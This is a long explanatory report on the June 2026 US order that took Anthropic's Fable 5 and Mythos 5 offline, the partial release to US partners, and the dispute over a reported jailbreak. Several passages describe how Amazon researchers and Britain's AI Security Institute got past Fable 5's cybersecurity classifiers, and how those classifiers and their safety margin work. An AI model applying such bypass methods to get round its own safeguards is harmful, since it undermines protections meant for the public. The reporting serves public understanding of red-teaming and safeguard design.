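# The US government's June 2026 permission for Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to trusted partners

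## The models, the partner program and the events of June 2026 in brief

On June 26, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the AI company Anthropic permission to supply its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, to a list of approved American organizations. The list had more than 100 names, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said the recipients "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

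On June 12, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a government license before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5 or its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly intervened to limit the release of a leading AI model. Mythos 5 had been offline for two weeks when the government permitted its release to trusted partners on June 26. That permission did not cover Fable 5, which came back on July 1, a day after the government dropped the controls on both models.

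Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of language models, had a lot to lose in June. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, Herrera and Nolan noted, and it had filed to go public.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had tight limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity limits and was available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers.

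Safety classifiers impose most of Fable 5's limits. These are smaller AI systems that screen exchanges as they happen and block requests or answers that look dangerous. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

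In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the company's best model. The payment company Stripe, an early tester, used Fable 5 to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job it estimated would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In Anthropic's tests on attack tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around them.

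A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole range of behavior that the safeguards should block. Anthropic conceded at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks. It said it aimed to make them so slow and costly to find that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Partly for that reason, it also began keeping customer traffic on both models for 30 days, since some attacks only show up across many requests.

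Anthropic had moved quickly toward a public release. In April it had held back an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, as too dangerous for general use. On May 28 it announced "swift progress" on safeguards and promised Mythos-level models for all customers within weeks, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that such a release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 it put Fable 5 on sale and called the safeguards robust enough, which is hard to reconcile with its statement a week earlier.

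### Why the skill cuts both ways

All large programs contain bugs. Some bugs are vulnerabilities, which an outsider can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. Code that does this is called an exploit. Defenders and attackers both start by reading the code, looking for a place where the programmer assumed something that may not be true, and writing a test to see whether the flaw is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker uses the flaw.

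Even a working exploit has legitimate uses. It proves that a suspected flaw is real, and security teams use exploits in penetration tests, or mock break-ins, to learn how far an intruder would get. When a user asks for help finding holes in a piece of code, a classifier often has little information for distinguishing defenders from attackers. In Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block such ambiguous requests along with the plainly harmful ones, and accepted that it would turn away some legitimate users.

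The scale of the skill is what made the question urgent. Within a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's own developers had not known about, some of them in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) contains three examples, all of which the software's maintainers have since patched:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many firewalls run on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
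- In FFmpeg, a video component inside a great many other programs, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it found several flaws and chained them together, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

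Mythos Preview did nearly all of this kind of searching with no human steering. Until recently, the work took rare expertise, so few people could find such flaws, which was a form of protection. A model that does the work cheaply removes that protection. Who gains the advantage then depends heavily on who gets the model first and how fast they can patch.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic planned to give defenders access to its Mythos models first. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations the models so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software and in the open-source code they depend on. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations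 that build or maintain critical software, committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In its June 2 post, it estimated that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By the time of the post, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. They were finding flaws faster than people could confirm them, tell whoever maintains the code, and get fixes written and installed.

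The same post announced the program's largest expansion, to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing therefore had partners outside the United States when Mythos 5 arrived a week later as a cheaper upgrade for organizations that already had access to Mythos Preview. The June 26 permission covered only organizations in the United States, so the foreign partners had to wait.

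Glasswing has since become part of Anthropic's expanded Cyber Verification Program, which opened on October 6. Security professionals can apply for its three tiers of access, and Anthropic said existing Glasswing members would move into the tier named Specialized Access. The models on offer by that date included Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5.

### Export licenses and deemed exports

The order that took the models offline was based on export-control law. An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled product or technology out of the country, and a company that exports without a required license faces penalties.

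Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Sharing it with an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to India. The June 12 order accordingly applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign person within it, as Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

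Such a rule requires a maker of machine parts to check shipping addresses and its staff's passports. Anthropic sells access over the internet to very large numbers of people and had never needed to know their nationality, so an order that restricted foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because of a dispute over a military contract. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted that the contract rule out both mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

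The government did more than end the contract. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the measures this way in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Herrera and Nolan noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American business.

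Anthropic went to court twice on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review one designation and filed a separate complaint in San Francisco against the wider ban. On March 27 the San Francisco court barred the government from carrying out the ban while the case went on, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

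The two courts have since ruled in opposite ways. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She called the government's record "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own software (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

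The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

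On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover every government contractor, according to *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (Reuters, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding Anthropic's products from defense work.

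The Pentagon case is legally unrelated to the June order, which another department issued under a different statute. But the two overlapped in mid-June, when the Pentagon treated Anthropic's models as too risky for its own use while the other department treated them as too powerful for foreigners to have.

### Dates

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and from Herrera and Nolan, except for the date of the executive order, which comes from a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

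- **June 2:** The White House issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over new models.
- **June 9:** Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale and gives Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a jailbreak of Fable 5.
- **June 12:** Lutnick's order reaches Anthropic just after 5 p.m. Eastern time, and by 10 p.m. the company has taken both models offline.
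- **June 26:** Lutnick lets Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the approved US organizations.
- **June 30:** The government lifts the export controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again to users around the world.

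## How the White House came to order the models offline

Only three accounts of the decision are on the record: a statement Anthropic published on the night of June 12; a post on X the next day by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump; and testimony to Congress in July by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. Bloomberg also obtained a copy of the order. Nearly everything else comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and whether it refused to act.

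### The partner list

The dispute began over access to Mythos Preview, weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. In the spring, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report based on a single unnamed official. The White House objected on security grounds and because it reportedly thought Anthropic lacked the computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more organizations.

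Those talks seem to have gone well at first. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. That was more than the 70 the administration had objected to a few weeks earlier. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cited a Washington Post report. The two groups total about 160, so they are probably the roughly 150 new organizations in the expansion Anthropic announced on June 2.

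Officials took this badly for two reasons. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says the additional organizations already had access when Anthropic disclosed them. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relayed that Anthropic took several days to provide their names, and that the administration began reviewing whether to impose export controls during that time. By this account, the government was considering controls before anyone at Amazon had tested Fable 5. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's classified systems, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before the June 9 release.

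All of this comes from the Post, whose report relied on two anonymous White House officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Gizmodo pointed out another reason for caution, which is that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is also Amazon's executive chairman. The Post disclosed this connection in its story. Amazon's warning looks less decisive if Anthropic had already provoked the government, as the Post reported. The account may still be accurate, but it would be good to have confirmation from another source.

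### SK Telecom

One of the added organizations was a South Korean phone company that the administration suspected of links to China. The Post did not name the company, but Wired later identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom had announced on June 4 that it had joined Project Glasswing, according to Digital Today. Soon after the expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off the company's access, and Anthropic did so at once.

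Accounts differ on whether the request came with a threat. The White House said it first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the access without any such threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported both accounts, and Wired's reporting agreed with the source's. If the source is right, Anthropic first heard of export controls in the June 12 order, but if the White House is right, the company knew in early June that they were a real possibility and put Fable 5 on sale anyway.

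The known evidence of Chinese ties is weak. Tom's Hardware found in SK Telecom's annual report that the company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. In 2004 SK Telecom formed a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom, and in 2006 it bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6 percent. It sold that stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion and still lists an interest in the joint venture worth roughly $17 million. These dealings fall well short of direct ties to the Communist Party, though officials may have had intelligence that they have not made public.

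Tom's Hardware attributed the security concern to the parent company, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive holdings in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos access in the same expansion, and none of these reports mentions a demand to remove it. If SK Group was the concern, it is odd that the complaint was about the affiliate with seven employees in China.

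SK Telecom denied the allegation. It said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", and told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims in the foreign press lacked verified facts. Anthropic still named the carrier among its local partners when it opened a Seoul office on June 17.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with cloud computing and belonged to Glasswing. In the days after June 9, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and got past some of its cybersecurity limits, reportedly by having the model read a codebase and fix the flaws in it. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

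Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials partly by chance, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. He already had a call with the officials scheduled for Thursday, June 11, on another subject. When he mentioned the jailbreak, they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

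That version favors Amazon, as expected given its sources. Other accounts make the contact look more deliberate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", which fits Politico's version better but doesn't confirm it.

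Bessent was a natural person to warn. He was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could damage banks and markets. He had also worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to restore contact between Anthropic and the government after the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported. Axios did not name them or describe what they had found, so it is unclear whether they had their own evidence or were passing on Amazon's.

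It is also unclear how much checking the government did before it acted. The White House asked the NSA to review Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that a user could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The ultimatum came less than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, leaving little time for a thorough review. A US official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could have been before or after the order.

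Kessler, the BIS head, addressed this on the record at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said of the order, attributing it instead to the government's own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, so the call that supposedly led to the order still has no official confirmation. However, several news organizations reported it from sources on different sides, and nobody involved has denied it.

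### Friday, June 12

An administration official and an Anthropic source gave different accounts of that Friday. The official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. The Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details, according to the source. The models stayed up past 2:30 p.m., when the 90 minutes would have run out.

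Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in several calls around this time. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and had not broken the model's safeguards as a whole. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico report that Nolan relayed. A US official told Axios that Lutnick also called Amodei, on Trump's instructions. Lutnick said that the company had to resolve the problem fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

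The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick imposed the license requirement and warned of criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

### Whether Anthropic refused

Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's former AI czar, gave its side of the story on Saturday. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that Amodei refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and that the administration then "reluctantly" issued the controls. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and he was stepping back from day-to-day work at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the White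 House's AI power center* (2026). His account is secondhand, but it is the fullest that anyone on the government's side has given under their own name.

The two sides differ on four points:

| Point | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Sacks | Take both models down within 90 minutes, a company source told Axios |
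| The explanation | Officials spent hours asking the company to work with them, they told Politico | A "national security threat" with no details, then a spoken description of one narrow jailbreak |
| The response | Amodei called the risk minor and refused to act | The company disputed the risk but did not refuse to resolve it, a source told Axios |
| The June 9 release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, an official told Axios | The government knew of the release in advance and did not object, a source told Axios |

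In both accounts, Amodei argued that the bypass was minor, and Anthropic did not agree to take the models down that afternoon. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summed up the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything". An Anthropic source, in Axios' *AI+* (2026), said the company immediately tried to learn what the threat was "so we could remediate it". Both could be honest descriptions of the same calls. If Anthropic thought the finding was trivial, it would have asked for evidence of something worse, and officials who had already decided the finding was serious could have taken that as stalling.

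Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. If the 90-minute deadline on Friday afternoon is real, Anthropic did not have time to build and test a new safeguard, so it could only withdraw the model. Even when it brought changes to Washington later in June, CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes were not good enough and that it had to do more, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

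Anthropic's complaint that it got no details is also somewhat overstated. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. By that night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and its statement disputed the findings at some length. But the government had not explained in writing which finding was dangerous and why, and that is a fair complaint about an order that carries criminal penalties.

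Claims that the government had accepted the June 9 release grew stronger over the following days. On June 13 Axios quoted a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. By June 15 Axios was reporting that Anthropic had received "explicit approval to deploy". Anthropic itself said only that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. It is hard to know what approval would have meant, because Anthropic did not need it. The June 2 executive order set up voluntary cooperation and deliberately avoided a licensing system. It is safer to believe the earlier account, that officials knew about the release and did not object.

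Officials had a different complaint about that executive order, telling Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. They did not say which part, and the order was voluntary, so a company could not violate it in any legal sense. But the remark suggests that some in the White House expected more deference than the text required.

### The other reasons officials gave

The jailbreak was the reason that Sacks gave in public. Anonymous officials offered others, and some of them do not fit together.

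The most alarming report came on June 13, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House had found out. Summarizing the same report a day later, Nolan wrote that the group was suspected of having already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. That much stronger claim does not appear in Albergotti's story.

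A leak from the partner program and a flaw in the public product's safeguards are separate problems with separate remedies. Fable 5 has blocks on cybersecurity work that a jailbreak could get around. Anthropic gave partners the Mythos models specifically for such work, so a group with access to Mythos would have had little use for Amazon's method.

Gizmodo suggested that the group was SK Telecom, the South Korean phone company. If so, the "access" was an account that Anthropic had openly granted and had already closed by June 12, and was no reason to take Fable 5 away from the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. This is consistent with the White House having raised SK Telecom earlier, in a separate conversation. Nobody has produced public evidence that a Chinese group used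 the jailbreak, and the claim should carry very little weight.

Another official told Axios on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Sacks, by contrast, said the administration wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Under his account, Anthropic could end the shutdown through its own work rather than having to wait for the government to finish. The controls came off 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, which favors Sacks's account, although the timing also fits the other official's estimate.

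Anger at Anthropic also played a part. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, explaining that some in the government had argued for giving Anthropic another chance after the Pentagon dispute and now looked foolish. Another source complained that the company and the administration "just speak in different languages". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem, had moved to fix it or pause access. These sources were also anonymous, but they are more credible than usual because officials defending a national security decision gain nothing by admitting that the company's attitude influenced it.

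Sacks and a White House official both denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, and no document contradicts them. But the official also said that Anthropic had communicated badly in both disputes, so the Pentagon dispute had at least shaped how people in the White House saw the company.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic already blocked customers in China by location. Extending that block to the rest of the world would not have limited the models to Americans, because it could not distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague.

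To comply while keeping the models online, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every individual user. Its business customers would have had to provide the same proof for each employee who used the models, and often for their own customers, whom Anthropic never deals with directly. Anthropic had no effective way to check any of this, Herrera and Nolan reported, and each mistake risked a penalty. Many of Anthropic's own foreign employees also needed the models for their work. Shutting the models down for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying that night.

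Anthropic called this the "net effect" of the order and said it believed there had been a misunderstanding. But the US official who spoke to Axios three weeks later said that Amodei called Lutnick back on Friday night after reading the letter and realizing that it meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is accurate, there was no misunderstanding, and the government used a restriction on foreigners to take the models offline for everyone. The account comes from one unnamed official, but it is consistent with the 1 p.m. demand, which Anthropic itself described as a demand to take both models down, with no distinction between Americans and foreigners.

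Fable 5 went offline a little before 10 p.m. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had been running a script that sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time. At 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script got an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8.

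Opus 4.8 and the rest of the Claude range stayed available, so most customers could keep working with a weaker model. Anthropic said the order did not affect access to any of its other models. Taken literally, that includes Mythos Preview, so Glasswing members would still have had the older model for finding flaws in their software, but they lost Mythos 5 after three days. Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report relayed by GovCon Wire, although the agency had reportedly been pushing for the controls.

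## What the reported jailbreak showed and how the safeguards were changed

Anthropic and the administration agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how much that mattered. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately blocked a lot of harmless work, so a user could get past them and still be far from anything dangerous. Judging the finding therefore requires knowing which requests the classifiers were set to block.

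### What the classifiers block

Anthropic explained on June 30 that the cybersecurity classifiers allow benign requests and block harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as a request to search code for vulnerabilities.

If Anthropic set the cutoff where ambiguous requests begin, a risky request would get through whenever a classifier mistook an ambiguous request for a benign one. Anthropic therefore sets the cutoff inside the benign group, so the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

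The figure given at launch, under 5 percent of sessions switching to Opus 4.8, includes justified blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted by mistake. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so someone who works on security all day would run into the classifiers far more often. On launch day, security workers were already joking online about the basic defensive tasks Fable 5 would not do, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes losing access to Fable 5 mid-session while using it to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

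In early July Anthropic published a finer breakdown, with four categories of request:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for hiding from antivirus software. The classifiers are meant to block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses are things that both criminals and professional testers do, such as breaking into systems and writing exploits. This category also includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Fable 5 blocks such requests until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
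- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses include debugging, secure coding and fixing flaws that someone has already identified. Any block here is a false alarm.

Finding vulnerabilities belongs to one of two categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. A classifier can't sort requests this way in advance, because nobody knows yet what flaws the code contains. This is probably one reason the margin has to be so wide.

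Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to do something within the safety margin, meaning something Anthropic blocks out of caution but considers unlikely to cause harm. It ranks minor jailbreaks below both narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

### What testers had found before the launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the two models on June 9, called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

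Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks that required the model to take several steps using software tools. It did not get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish, and it cautioned that these were interim results from a short testing period.

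The institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak appears to go further than anything publicly attributed to Amazon. Anthropic disclosed that progress in its launch post on June 9, three days before the order. If officials considered any working bypass of Fable 5 unacceptable, they had grounds to object then.

### The Amazon finding and Anthropic's tests

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

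According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested the model on open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The reported results therefore did not include any previously unknown flaws in software that people use, the kind of finding that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same things. It reported two results:

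- Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.
- Every model it tested reproduced the one demonstration. The list included those three along with GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

Haiku 4.5 is at the bottom of Anthropic's range, so if it could write the demonstration, the demonstration is weak evidence of dangerous new abilities. Anthropic did not say whether Haiku 4.5 could also find the flaws.

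Anthropic ran these tests itself, in response to a claim against it, and gave few details. It did not report how many attempts each model needed or how much help each got, such as a pointer to the right part of the code. The publicly recorded flaws are also a poor test of ability, since the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. This problem affects Fable 5's results as much as the weaker models', but it doesn't affect the results on the planted flaws.

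Nearly 150 security leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They said that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results, but most of them had not read Amazon's paper, so their support was less independent than it appeared. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, had at least spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals already knew other models could do, but much weaker evidence about the paper.

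### A defender's routine or a national security threat

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the paper after Anthropic gave it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have seen it. Moussouris created the Pentagon's first bug bounty program and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders need an AI model to do, which is to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. She said the resulting code was a set of scripts for testing patches, which took several manual steps to produce. She also argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense.

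People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the output differently, telling Axios that the company was worried about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", or exploits that show a flaw is real. Both descriptions can fit the same code, because a script that checks whether a patch works often has to try to exploit the flaw, and running it against an unpatched machine may show an attacker how to get in.

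Moussouris is persuasive about the harm but less so when she says there was no bypass. Fable 5 refused the work at first and did it when the researchers approached it another way, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic's own July list also makes the single exploit demonstration harder to dismiss as an intrusion into the safety margin than the rest of the finding. Under that list, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but exploit development is high-risk and Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The list makes no exception for exploits that Haiku 4.5 could write.

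Officials took the jailbreak far more seriously. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of the Mythos model "that pose a national security threat". Sacks said Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

An administration official also told Axios that the government was not worried about other companies' models because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This helps explain why Anthropic's comparison tests did not settle the matter. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The June order did not cover GPT-5.5. To the official, the danger depended on the strength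 of the model behind the safeguards. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was Mythos 5, which scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, according to Anthropic's system card.

The officials' case therefore depends on whether a technique that worked on easy flaws would also have worked on hard ones. If so, anyone who knew the technique could have had something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the tests the company described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

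Testers could have answered this by using Amazon's technique on the June 9 version of Fable 5 and giving it code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 miss. If Fable 5 found those flaws about as often as Mythos 5 does, the officials were right to be alarmed, but if it missed them as the weaker models do, the bypass was minor, as Anthropic said. The testers would need to be independent and to repeat the experiment for exploits.

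The government has not published the results of any such test, the NSA's review of the finding, or the details of its own evaluation. Amazon's paper never came out either, and by June 19 the security podcast Three Buddy Problem had discussed its absence in *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* (2026). Axios reported that the administration publicly responded to the researcher Anthropic had consulted by calling her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly.

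Anthropic's argument is stronger on the public evidence. It named the models it tested and reported what they did, while officials gave only a conclusion. But that evidence consists of Anthropic's own tests and the opinion of a reader it chose, so a classified result could still overturn this assessment.

### The new classifier

Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor, but it worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stops the specific technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the rest, it said, the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

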